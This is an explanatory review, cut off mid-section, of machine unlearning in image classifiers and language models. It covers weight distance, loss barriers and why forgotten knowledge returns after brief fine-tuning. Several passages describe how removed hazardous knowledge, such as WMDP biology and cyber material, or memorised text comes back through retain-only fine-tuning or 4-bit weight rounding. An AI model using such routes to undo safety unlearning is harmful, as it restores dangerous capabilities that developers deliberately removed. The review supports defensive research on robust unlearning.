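# Weight-space proximity, shared loss basins and the speed of relearning after unlearning

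## Background: unlearning, distance between weights, loss basins and relearning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove what a trained model learned from part of its training data, without retraining it from scratch. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the erasure of their data, but a model that has memorised a record still contains it after the record is deleted from the database. Publishers want language models to stop reproducing their books. Developers also want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer.

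Most unlearning methods use fine-tuning, which means training the finished model briefly with a new objective. The effect is often fragile, and a little more fine-tuning can restore much of the forgotten knowledge, in some experiments even when the new training data contain none of it. A network with n weights is a point in n-dimensional space, and training moves that point. One explanation for the fragility is that unlearning moves the point only a short distance, so relearning has only a short distance to cover. A competing explanation is based on which parts of the network changed, and another on how the loss surface curves around the unlearned model. Most of the terms used to compare these explanations predate unlearning research.

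### Original, unlearned and retrained models

*Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the usual definition of unlearning. A learning algorithm trains on a dataset and produces the original model. Someone then asks for part of the dataset, the forget set, to be removed. The rest is the retain set. Running the same algorithm from scratch on the retain set produces the retrained model. An unlearning algorithm instead alters the original model to produce an unlearned model, which should be indistinguishable from the retrained one. The unlearned model should also preserve its utility, meaning its performance on everything the model was meant to keep.

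The retrained model is the standard because nothing in it can have come from the forget set. It may still do well on the forget set. A classifier that was never trained on a particular photograph of a dog will usually label it correctly, so perfectly unlearning that photograph would usually leave the label unchanged. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining as the common gold standard, but prohibitively expensive for large language models. The definition of unlearning is also looser for these models, because nobody can list every document from which a model might have learned some virology. The forget set is therefore a sample of text on the subject, and the retain set is typically unrelated text that helps to preserve general ability.

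The methods differ mainly in what they do to the forget set. Gradient ascent raises the training loss on the forget set but has no mechanism for protecting the retain set (Cheng and Amiri, 2026, *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*). Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimization), which is adapted from preference training, treats the forget set's answers as rejected responses and pushes the model away from the original model's predictions on that set. RMU (representation misdirection unlearning) pushes an intermediate layer's activations on forget text towards random features and keeps its activations on retain text near the original model's. SCRUB, which was first developed for classifiers, trains the model to diverge from the original's predictions on the forget set and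 match them on the retain set. Circuit breakers turn the internal representations of harmful material away from their original directions and keep other representations where they were.

All six start from the original weights, and the runs are short. Pal and colleagues explain that the forget loss rewards divergence from the pretrained model, so a long run can wreck it. RMU's default on one of the standard benchmarks is a single pass over the data. The small movement in weight space is therefore partly a result of the procedure.

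Work on unlearning in language models often uses three benchmarks. In TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a model learns facts about invented authors and must then forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of four-option questions on hazardous knowledge, chiefly in biology and cybersecurity, on which an unlearned model should do no better than chance. MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-way Evaluation) tests the removal of Harry Potter books or news articles, and its scores cover word-for-word recall, knowledge of the content, and signs that the text was in the training data. In Pal and colleagues' tests on Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, RMU cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from about 65 to 31 per cent, where chance is 25. The model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 58.5 to 57.5.

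Extraction strength is another score for language models. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how little of a text the model needs as a prompt to complete the rest exactly. A model that reproduces a passage from its first few words scores near 1.

### How far the weights have moved

Write w0 for the original weights and w1 for the unlearned weights. The displacement is the difference w1 − w0, and its size is the L2 distance:

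‖w1 − w0‖ = √( Σ (w1,i − w0,i)² ), with the sum running over every weight i.

The L2 distance between two models is the ordinary straight-line distance between their weight vectors. Much of its appeal is that computing it requires no data. However, it doesn't measure how large a change is relative to the original weights. If every weight changes by 0.0001, the L2 distance is about 0.3 in a classifier with 11 million weights and about 8.4 in a language model with seven billion. Raw distances are therefore not comparable across architectures, so researchers commonly divide them by the length of the original weight vector.

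A harder difficulty is that many different weight settings compute the same function, so two networks can behave identically while their weights look unrelated. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) demonstrates this on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Wang randomly shuffled the 8,960 intermediate neurons in one of the model's blocks, the repeated units that make up such a model, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing connections together. The block's output stayed the same to within rounding error, but the cosine similarity (1 for weight vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) between its feed-forward weights and those of the instruction-tuned version of the same block fell from about 1.000 to 0.002.

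So a large displacement in weight space need not mean that the model's function has changed. Fine-tuning does not shuffle neurons at random, and in practice the distances between a model and its fine-tuned versions carry some information. But someone could move an unlearned model far from the original along a direction that leaves its function unchanged, and the large distance would not reflect any forgetting.

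### Barriers and basins

Distance also ignores the terrain between the two models. To bring it in, researchers build the models that lie on the straight line from one to the other,

w(t) = (1 − t)·w0 + t·w1, with t running from 0 to 1,

and measure the loss L of each. No training takes place here. In the halfway model w(0.5), every weight is simply the average of the two corresponding weights. The barrier is the furthest that the loss on this line climbs above a straight line drawn between the two endpoint losses:

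barrier = max over t of { L(w(t)) − [ (1 − t)·L(w0) + t·L(w1) ] }.

At t = 0 the expression is zero, so the barrier cannot be negative. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) applies this formula to small GPT-2 language models. Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is zero or close to zero. A mode is a solution to which training converges. A loss basin is a region of weight space in which the loss on a stated dataset stays low. The usual evidence that two models share a basin is the lack of a barrier between them.

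Cheng and Amiri instead measure how far the curve rises above the worse of the two endpoints. The two conventions give the same result when the endpoints are equally good, but can give very different results for an original model and an unlearned one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss on the forget set is 0.2 for the original model and 3.0 for the unlearned one. The straight line between those losses passes through 1.6 at the midpoint. If the halfway model has a loss of 2.5, the formula gives a barrier of at least 0.9. Measured from the worse endpoint, there may be no barrier, since 2.5 is below 3.0. If the halfway model has a loss of 0.4, there is no barrier at that point under either convention, even though the endpoints have very different losses. The formula ignores a plain difference in loss between the endpoints, as *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics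 in Grokking* (2026) states explicitly.

For this reason some definitions add a condition. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), two models count as linearly connected only if their own losses on the dataset are comparable. An original model and its unlearned version can meet this condition on the retain set but not on the forget set, where unlearning is meant to make their losses differ. A claim that unlearning stayed inside the original's basin is therefore about loss on the retain set or a general sample of text, and it leaves open how forget-set loss changed along the way.

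Cheng and Amiri define loss barriers separately for the retain set and the forget set when they compare two unlearned models. On the retain set, a barrier is a sudden rise in loss along the path between the models. On the forget set, where both models should have high loss, it is a sudden fall, which means the knowledge reappears somewhere between two models that have forgotten it. Cheng and Amiri also interpolated linearly between original and unlearned language models on MUSE and found that forgetting builds up unevenly. The model can behave almost like the original for much of the path, with strong forgetting only near particular regions, and word-for-word recall fades before knowledge of the content.

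Even with the dataset fixed, the shape of a basin depends on the kind of score. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of several language models and marked the generated answers right or wrong. The scores hardly changed up to some amount of noise, and beyond it the model lost the ability entirely, which gave the basin a flat floor and steep walls. The same landscape was smooth, with no such edge, when they scored the probabilities that the model assigned to text. The floor was also flat only in most directions. For Qwen2.5-7B on a safety test, they found with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions left the score unchanged at a given noise level, but a short step in the worst direction they found destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning fell between these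 extremes. A direction learned from data like the model's own training data behaved much like a random one, while ten steps on harmful examples quickly weakened the model's safety behaviour but not its mathematics and coding.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends in a given direction. For a direction v of length 1, it equals vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A high value means that the slope of the loss changes quickly in that direction, so the loss can have low curvature where it is nearly level or where it slopes steadily. Like the barrier, curvature depends on the dataset used to compute the loss.

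### Where the idea of a shared basin came from

The straight-line test became a standard tool through work unrelated to forgetting. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied how much the outcome of training depends on chance, particularly on the order of the training examples. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random distortions of the images. Then they evaluated 30 evenly spaced models on the line between the finished copies. They measured the barrier using classification error instead of loss, as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two endpoints, and treated anything under 2 percentage points as no barrier.

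When the copies split at the very start of training, the barrier was about as high as possible for every network except the smallest, a classifier of handwritten digits. Accuracy fell to random guessing somewhere on the line between the copies, though both copies worked well. When the copies split later, the barrier shrank and then vanished. It was gone for splits after 3 per cent of training in ResNet-20, a small network trained on the CIFAR-10 images, and after 20 per cent in ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Copies that split later had less training left, which might have explained this, but Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with full-length training after every split, and the results barely differed. From an early point in training, a classifier therefore ends up in the same linearly connected region whatever the order of the remaining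 data.

Frankle and colleagues also measured L2 distance and found that copies without a barrier between them were still far apart. For ResNet-20, the distance between two such copies was more than half the distance the network covers over all of training, yet every network on the line between them reached full accuracy. The distance also did not change visibly at the point where the barrier disappeared, and they concluded that L2 distance has "no clear interpretation". The number of images on which two full-sized copies disagreed did not track the barrier either. In image classifiers, at least, closeness and basin membership are separate properties, so an argument about unlearning that infers one from the other needs evidence for that inference.

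Neyshabur and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning in 2020. In experiments on images, they found that training from pretrained weights keeps a model in one basin of the loss landscape, and that separately fine-tuned copies end up close together in weight space and use similar features. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports a less uniform result for text. Copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on tasks such as recognising paraphrases, tended to end up in one of a few basins rather than all in the same one. The broad pattern is still widely accepted for language models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to combine models by averaging their weights, ranks a shared pretrained starting point as the most important factor in whether two models connect.

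Wang recently interpolated between the weights of current base language models and their instruction-tuned versions, and measured the loss on a sample of Wikipedia text. In four models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, the loss fell steadily from the tuned end to the base end, where it was 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Since the loss never rose above its value at the tuned end, it could not exceed the straight line between the endpoint losses by more than the difference between them, so the barrier in these models is at most 0.09 nats.

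The pattern did not hold for every model. In Llama-3.2-1B, whose tuning had moved the weights further relative to their size than in any other model Wang examined, the loss rose by about 2.7 nats. It rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats in two specialised versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one for code and one for mathematics. Both were built from the same base model by long additional training on their subject. A common ancestor is evidently not enough to prevent such a rise if the later training is long or intensive enough. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a single-author preprint and a sample of only 24 passages. Wang also measured the rise from the tuned endpoint, not by the formula above, and describes such interpolation tests as future work in the preprint's own discussion section.

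Unlearning is a brief fine-tuning run, so these results suggest that an unlearned model will share a basin with the original, but they don't establish it. In the experiments of Frankle and Neyshabur, the models at both ends of the line came from training that lowered the loss on a common kind of task. Unlearning deliberately raises a loss, and gradient ascent has no term that keeps the other losses low. Whether an unlearned model has stayed in the original's basin on the retain set therefore needs to be measured in each case.

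### Measuring relearning

Relearning means fine-tuning an unlearned model and recording how much of the forgotten knowledge returns. The fine-tuning data may include some of the forget set. In retain-only relearning they include none of it, so any knowledge that returns must come from the weights or from generalisation. In both cases, the result is a curve a(s), the score on the forgotten material after s optimisation steps. There are three common ways to reduce this curve to a single number.

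One way to measure relearning is to count the steps until the score reaches a chosen level, say 80 per cent accuracy. This is relearning speed in the strict sense, and a recent metric called relearning convergence delay is also based on recovery time. A second way is to fix a budget, perhaps 100 steps or one pass over the data, and report the score at the end. A third is to take the area under the score curve up to the budget, which amounts to the average score during relearning. Pal and colleagues come closest to the second approach. They fine-tuned language models that had unlearned WMDP material with NPO on school mathematics problems or news articles, and plotted the WMDP score against the number of fine-tuning samples, up to 600. Some of the forgotten knowledge returned, although neither dataset was about weapons or hacking.

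The choice among these measures can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, two unlearned models start at zero accuracy. Model P climbs evenly to 60 per cent in ten steps and stays there, while model Q climbs evenly to 90 per cent over a hundred steps. With a threshold of 50 per cent, P recovers in about 8 steps and Q in about 56, so Q looks more robust. With a threshold of 80 per cent, P looks more robust because it never reaches the threshold. P also looks more robust at the end of a 100-step budget, when it has recovered to 60 per cent and Q to 90. By the area under the curve, Q looks more robust, because its accuracy averages 45 per cent over the budget and P's averages 57. A claim that one method "resists relearning" better than another therefore means little unless the measure is known, and the whole curve is more informative than any of the three numbers.

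None of the numbers means much alone, either, because fine-tuning on the forget set would teach it to any model, including one that had never seen it. An unlearned model suggests retained knowledge when it relearns in fewer steps than a model retrained without the forget set. Suppose the unlearned model regains 80 per cent accuracy in 20 steps. If the retrained model needs 25 steps to reach the same level, the unlearned model kept almost nothing that helped it relearn. If the retrained model needs 2,000 steps, the unlearned model kept nearly everything.

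A fixed budget has the same weakness. With enough steps, both models reach the top, and the final score then depends on the size of the budget. The models may also start at different levels. The retrained classifier already gets many forget-set images right by generalising, while a model fresh from gradient ascent may do worse on them than the retrained one. Its early recovery then repairs damage and is not evidence that a memory survived. The area under the curve combines the starting level with the rate of improvement, so a model that never forgot properly gets a large area from its high starting level alone. Subtracting the retrained model's area, measured under the same learning rate, batch size and data order, removes at least the part that any model would have gained.

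This comparison is easy to make for image classifiers, which can be retrained in hours. It is also feasible on TOFU, where the facts concern invented authors that a language model cannot have learned about before the TOFU training. WMDP has no such baseline because the relevant knowledge is scattered through the model's pretraining text. Studies on WMDP usually compare against the original model instead, which shows how much knowledge there was to recover but not how fast a model without that knowledge would have learned it.

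The retrained model is most useful as a baseline when relearning uses only retain data. Fine-tuning the retrained model on that data should leave its forget-set score near the level it had already reached through generalisation. If the same fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's score well above that level, the unlearned model has recovered something that the fine-tuning data did not supply. Siddiqui and colleagues built their study of image classifiers around this comparison.

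## The case that unlearned models recover quickly because they stay near the original

The proximity argument explains fast relearning by how little unlearning changes a model's weights. It runs as follows:

- Unlearning is a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate.
- Such a run moves the weights only a little, and no barrier separates the original model from the unlearned one.
- Weights that have barely moved keep most of the structure that held the knowledge.
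- A few steps of further fine-tuning are therefore enough to restore it.

The learning rates are documented, and researchers have measured some of the distances and barriers. But they have largely inferred that nearby weights keep the knowledge and that this makes recovery fast.

### Small steps and small distances

The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the peak rates used in three unlearning benchmarks for language models. MUSE uses 10⁻⁵ (0.00001), TOFU uses three rates between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, and RWKU searches between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. Pretraining of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴, thirty times the MUSE rate. However, the paper compares unlearning only with pretraining, and ordinary fine-tuning also tends to use lower rates than pretraining.

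The learning rates are low because higher ones wreck the model. Even at MUSE's small rate, gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of a model's utility, while adding a term to protect the retain set limited the drop to 18 per cent. Practice seems to have changed little since. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives a typical range of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ for MUSE and TOFU.

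A low learning rate doesn't guarantee a small displacement, since many small steps can add up. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured the displacement directly for models that had unlearned part of TOFU. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, the L2 distance from the original ranged from 0.57 for gradient difference to 0.88 for gradient ascent, with NPO and RMU in between. In the three-billion-weight version, the range was 0.94 to 1.51. A distance of 0.88 spread evenly over a billion weights would change each by about 0.00003. Methods that unlearn by setting selected weights to zero moved the same two models by roughly 80 to 190, so the usual methods stay close to the original by comparison.

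Zhang and colleagues also tested closeness through quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size. The step size is the largest absolute weight in a group divided by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the step is 0.01 at 4 bits and about 0.0006 at 8 bits. Shifting a weight by 0.00003 would then change its rounded value about once in 300 cases at 4 bits and once in 20 at 8 bits. Rounding an unlearned model to 4 bits should therefore produce a model very similar to the rounded original.

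The experiments supported this. On MUSE, models unlearned with a term to preserve utility kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83 per cent after 4-bit rounding. After one version of gradient ascent, a model kept 13 per cent of its knowledge of the Harry Potter books, and rounding raised that to about 89 per cent. Rounding uses no data, so the recovered knowledge must still have been in the unlearned weights.

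There is good evidence that these language models kept much of their knowledge because unlearning changed their weights so little. That evidence is weaker support for claims about relearning, because fine-tuning follows a gradient rather than rounding weights to a grid, as quantization does. The claim about barriers also has less support in language models than in image classifiers, where one group has measured distance, barriers and relearning on the same unlearned models.

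### A controlled experiment on image classifiers

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses small image classifiers because they allow unlearning to be checked against a known correct result. A forget set of specific images has clear boundaries, accuracy is easy to measure, and retraining takes about three hours on one consumer graphics card. Language models lack these advantages, and they may also infer a forgotten fact from facts they retain.

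The main experiments use ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Siddiqui and colleagues trained the original model for 300 epochs (passes over the data) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The forget set contained 500 images, either 10 per cent of the aeroplane class or 1 per cent of the whole training set, drawn from all classes. Each unlearning method then ran for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

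Although that rate is low, the run lasts a third as long as the original training, far longer than the single pass that RMU makes by default on language models. Siddiqui and colleagues gave every method the same long budget so that differences in efficiency wouldn't affect the comparison.

Relearning lasted 10 epochs, again at 10⁻⁵, on the retain set plus 0 (retain-only relearning), 10 or 100 images from the forget set. The score was accuracy on forget-set images held out from relearning for every model. The retrained model, which served as a baseline, went through the same procedure.

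### Why only atypical images are informative

The choice of images to forget matters a great deal because the retrained model can correctly label ordinary images it has never seen. It scores almost 100 per cent on typical CIFAR-10 aeroplanes before any relearning, so there is almost no accuracy to recover, and an unlearning method that leaves the original model unchanged looks perfect.

Siddiqui and colleagues sorted the images by a published consistency score, which estimates how reliably classifiers label an image that was not in their training data, and tried forget sets of typical, random and atypical aeroplanes. With typical images, every method behaved like the retrained model. Random images gave almost the same result, because a random sample of a class is mostly typical.

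The methods differed only on the atypical set. A classifier can usually recognise an odd aeroplane, such as one seen from a strange angle, only if it has memorised the image. The retrained model scored a little under 50 per cent on these images, so a score near 100 per cent is a sign that an unlearned model still has them memorised.

This makes the experiment precise but narrow. It covers memorised exceptions, about 1 per cent of the training set, and not knowledge that a model can rebuild from the rest of its data. In language models, memorised passages of a novel are closer to these exceptions than a general understanding of virology is.

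### Recovery without any forgotten examples

SCRUB, circuit breakers and random relabelling (which gives each forget-set image a new random label at every step) all reduced accuracy on the atypical aeroplanes to around 50 per cent, close to that of the retrained model. After ten epochs of training on the retain set alone, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent for all three, while the retrained model's accuracy barely changed.

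In a longer test with 300 epochs of relearning, the retrained model still stayed at about 50 per cent. The recovery therefore can't be something that any competent classifier would learn from the retain set.

Accuracy also returned to nearly 100 per cent for many methods when the forget set was drawn from all ten classes, while the retrained model's remained very low. The recovery therefore can't be mainly due to a shift towards the label "aeroplane". The retain set contains 4,500 other aeroplanes, and training on them could make a model more likely to answer "aeroplane" in doubtful cases, but that wouldn't raise accuracy across all ten classes. Adding 100 images from the ten-class forget set to the relearning data didn't help the retrained model either, since learning one atypical image does little for a different one.

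Membership inference, a standard privacy test, failed to reveal the difference between the SCRUB model and the retrained one. The test uses a model's outputs to predict whether an image was in its training data. Its accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance on both models, at 51.6 per cent for SCRUB and 52.2 per cent for the retrained model, though the SCRUB model regained nearly all the forgotten images and the retrained model regained none. Siddiqui and colleagues used a simple version of the test and note that a stronger one might do better.

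Siddiqui and colleagues also rounded the classifiers' weights, but unlike Zhang and colleagues, who had done this with language models, they found that rounding did not reverse unlearning. Forget-set accuracy stayed where unlearning had left it until precision fell to around 8 bits, when the classifiers stopped working altogether. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that language models, which have far more weights, change less per weight during unlearning. Whatever the reason, the classifiers were close enough to the original for fine-tuning to reverse unlearning but not for rounding to do so, which means the two kinds of experiment test for different degrees of closeness.

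### Distances and barriers

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 12 unlearning methods, including three they designed to separate the unlearned model from the original. They looked for a property of the weights that distinguished the resistant methods from the vulnerable ones. Their chart of L2 distances has a logarithmic scale and no printed values, so it is more reliable for ranking the methods than for reading exact distances. The table lists the clearest cases, all for ResNet-18 and the atypical aeroplanes.

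| Method | Trains on the forget set? | L2 distance from the original | Barrier | Forget-set accuracy after retain-only relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | Yes | Small | Not reported | Nearly 100% |
| SCRUB | Yes | Small | None | Nearly 100% |
| Circuit breakers | Yes | Small | None | Nearly 100% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | Yes | Fairly small | Largest | High |
| L1-sparse fine-tuning | No | Larger | Present | Lower |
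| Fine-tuning with weight decay | No | Larger | Present | 66% |

L1-sparse fine-tuning and fine-tuning with weight decay both train only on the retain set while shrinking the weights. The first penalises the weights' absolute values, and the second penalises their squares. The same training without a penalty failed to unlearn the images at all, which fits the view that the weights have to move. Two methods designed to move the weights far from the original moved them farthest, and both resisted relearning better than any earlier method. One of them adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, which alone moves the weights a distance of about 66 in a network of this size.

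To look for barriers, Siddiqui and colleagues interpolated both the weights and the normalisation-layer statistics, and plotted accuracy on the test, retain and forget sets instead of loss. Accuracy held up along the whole line to the SCRUB model, but collapsed partway along the lines to the retrained model and to the models produced by the more resistant methods.

The loss barrier between the original and retrained models is weaker evidence than it looks. The two models share only their starting weights, and Frankle and colleagues found that classifiers that diverge this early almost always end up with a barrier between them, even when trained on the same images. Retraining on the full dataset in a new order would probably have produced a barrier too, even though the model would still have memorised every forget-set image. Two models with a barrier on the straight line between them may also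 still be connected by a curved path along which the loss stays low, and Cheng and Amiri look for such paths too.

Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that L2 distance predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than the loss barrier does. Their main reason is connectivity-based fine-tuning, one of their own methods, which deliberately raises the loss halfway between the original and unlearned models. It produced a larger barrier than the other methods but only a modest distance, and the model still relearned the forgotten images. This case is useful because barrier and distance were otherwise correlated. But it is a single method on one dataset, and the same method was quite resistant on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

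### How much of the difference distance explains

The proximity argument depends on distance causing some methods to resist relearning, but the experiment shows only that distance and resistance tend to go together across a dozen methods that also differ in many other ways. Siddiqui and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, and they ran each experiment once, reasoning that the differences were large. A single run is reasonable evidence for a jump from 50 to 100 per cent, but weaker evidence for ranking methods with similar results.

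The biggest difference between the methods is what they train on. Random relabelling, SCRUB and circuit breakers train the model to respond differently to the images in the forget set. The two weight-shrinking methods never use the forget set, and the memories fade while training continues on the rest of the data. Teaching a model new answers may leave the old memory intact, whereas general erosion may destroy it. If so, the same pattern would appear even if distance had no effect of its own.

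Shrinking the weights also makes the L2 distance misleadingly large. ResNets contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Halving every weight that feeds into such a layer makes the distance large but hardly changes the layer's output once its statistics have adjusted. Some of the distance these methods produce may therefore be unrelated to forgetting.

Some models may relearn poorly simply because unlearning damaged them. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods best at preventing recovery had the lowest test accuracy. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports an extreme case among versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned WMDP material. Some recovered little because their general behaviour had already collapsed, while a model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions. Siddiqui and colleagues'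 image classifiers were far from collapse. Even the noisiest of them labelled about 86 per cent of test images correctly after unlearning, so damage can explain only part of their resistance.

Comparing runs of a single method avoids most of these problems, and Siddiqui and colleagues include such a comparison in their appendices. They varied how long they fine-tuned with weight decay to study the method's efficiency, and recorded forget-set accuracy before and after relearning on the retain set alone.

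| Epochs of unlearning | Before relearning | After relearning | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 87% |
| 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 71% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% | 55% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 42% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, taking the original accuracy as 100 per cent. Relearning restored a smaller share of the lost accuracy after longer unlearning. A longer run with weight decay presumably moves the model further from the original, so this result supports the proximity argument better than the comparison across methods does.

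This is still not a direct test, because Siddiqui and colleagues don't report distances for these models and longer training also gives the memories more time to fade. Test accuracy rose from 88 to 93 per cent while the 100-epoch model was relearning, so some of its gain on the forget set probably came from a general recovery in performance. Even so, its final score on the forget set was well above the retrained model's, which was just under 50 per cent, so the method had not removed everything.

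### What the recovery curves show about speed

The proximity argument is about how quickly unlearned models recover, but in their main results Siddiqui and colleagues report accuracy after a fixed 10 epochs. At the batch size of 128 they used for the original training, 10 epochs on the retain set are almost 3,900 steps, which could hide large differences in speed.

The appendices also plot forget-set accuracy throughout relearning, for the aeroplanes and for the forget set drawn from all classes. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the vulnerable methods reach near-perfect accuracy after "only a small amount of model fine-tuning". The curves for the most resistant methods are nearly flat, which the researchers take to mean that more relearning might not help. The difference between the methods is clearest when the forget set comes from all classes.

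Relearning speed in steps is hard to read from these plots. Siddiqui and colleagues don't report how long any method took to reach a given accuracy. They recorded accuracy every 10 steps, which would hide any differences in the first few updates. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, with labels from 1 to 100, but the full run should be much longer than 100 steps. The axis may count recordings instead of steps, in which case the labels stand for 10 to 1,000 steps.

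The flat curves also suggest that distance alone may not explain why some models resist relearning. If a resistant model only had further to move in weight space, its accuracy should rise late or slowly. Accuracy that stays flat suggests instead that there is little left to recover, or that relearning isn't moving the weights towards recovering it.

A simpler possibility is that the relearning run was too weak to bring a distant model back. Siddiqui and colleagues trained the original model with Adam, an optimiser that typically changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. If they used it for relearning too, 3,900 steps at 10⁻⁵ could move a weight by at most about 0.04, if every step went the same way. If the steps pointed in random directions, the total movement would be nearer 0.0006. The noise-based method shifts a typical weight by about 0.02 at the outset.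 A model doesn't have to return to its exact original weights to recover, but a run this weak favours any unlearning method that moves the model far from them.

Longer relearning runs at several learning rates would help settle this. The 300-epoch run comes closest, but it covered only the retrained model and three methods that leave the model near the original: SCRUB, circuit breakers and NegGrad+, a form of gradient difference. For the resistant methods, relearning lasted 10 epochs.

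Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that uses the whole curve. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set, and at each step they take its error on that set and subtract the error of a model fully trained on it. The sum of these gaps over K steps is the relearning convergence delay:

delay = Σ [ error after t steps of relearning − error of the fully trained model ], for t from 0 to K.

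Like the area under the recovery curve, this total depends on the starting level as well as the speed of recovery. Tran and Woo assume that relearning eventually reaches the fully trained model's error, which is reasonable when relearning uses the forget set. The assumption fails if relearning uses only retain data and the curve stays flat, and the total then grows for as long as training continues. The measure could still rank Siddiqui and colleagues' models over a fixed number of steps, but it wouldn't distinguish a memory that returns slowly from one that has gone.

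### Other datasets and a larger network

Siddiqui and colleagues repeated the relearning tests in three other settings. On CIFAR-100, the forget set was 50 atypical images of apples, a tenth of the class. The retrained model again had low accuracy on the forget set, and the unlearning methods differed more from one another than they had on the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes. The results resembled those for the forget set drawn from all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

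ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, almost twice as many as ResNet-18. Resistant and vulnerable methods were still distinguishable on the larger network, but their order changed. The method that explicitly maximises distance had been the most resistant on ResNet-18 but became vulnerable on ResNet-34. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to reusing the ResNet-18 settings without tuning them. If they are right, the method may not have moved the larger network far enough. Measuring the distance would have shown whether this happened.

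The check on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, is less convincing than their summary of it. They describe the retrained model's forget-set accuracy after relearning as close to 50 per cent, but their table gives 63.5 per cent, down from 67.5 before. SCRUB started at 85.7 per cent, so it had forgotten much less than the retrained model, and it rose to 93.4 per cent. That gain of about 8 points is far smaller than the jump on CIFAR-10. The accuracies before relearning are all whole multiples of 1/77, so the test probably used only 77 images, each worth 1.3 points.

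These repetitions support, with varying strength, the finding that retain-only relearning can restore memorised images. They provide almost no evidence on whether distance is the reason, because Siddiqui and colleagues published distances and barriers only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. So the evidence for distance as a predictor in image classifiers comes from one network and one dataset. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tried it on language models, it ranked the methods poorly.

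## The case that where the change falls matters more than its size

L2 distance treats changes of the same size alike, whether they fall on a part of the network used only for the forget set or on one used for every sentence. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues argue that this is why L2 distance predicts relearning poorly in language models. In their view, forgetting lasts when unlearning changes the weights that matter for the forget set and spares those that matter for the retain set. Two other groups look for the decisive change in a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads a text. All the experiments in this section use language models.

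### Why relearning barely moves some weights

Most weights in a language model belong to linear layers. Such a layer multiplies each input xⱼ by a weight Wᵢⱼ and adds up the results to produce an output zᵢ. Training changes each weight according to the gradient of the loss L, which is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) · xⱼ.

The gradient for a weight has the weight's input xⱼ as a factor, so a text that leaves xⱼ at zero produces no gradient for any weight attached to that input. Suppose an input is active only when the text is about one of TOFU's invented authors. Unlearning can change the weights attached to that input, because the forget set activates it. Retain-only relearning never activates it, so those weights keep their unlearned values.

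The argument is exact only for inputs that are completely inactive on the retain data, and Chen and colleagues note that nearly every weight matters to some degree for both sets. A weak input produces a small gradient, but that doesn't guarantee a small movement. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weight with small but consistent gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. Chen and colleagues describe the argument as local and first-order, and they expect it to weaken when the relearning data include part of the forget set, which activates the inputs again.

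### The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap

Chen and colleagues turn the idea into a score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), which they can compute in four steps without any relearning.

1. Run the original model on 128 short passages from each set, and record the average strength of every input j on forget text (fⱼ) and on retain text (rⱼ).
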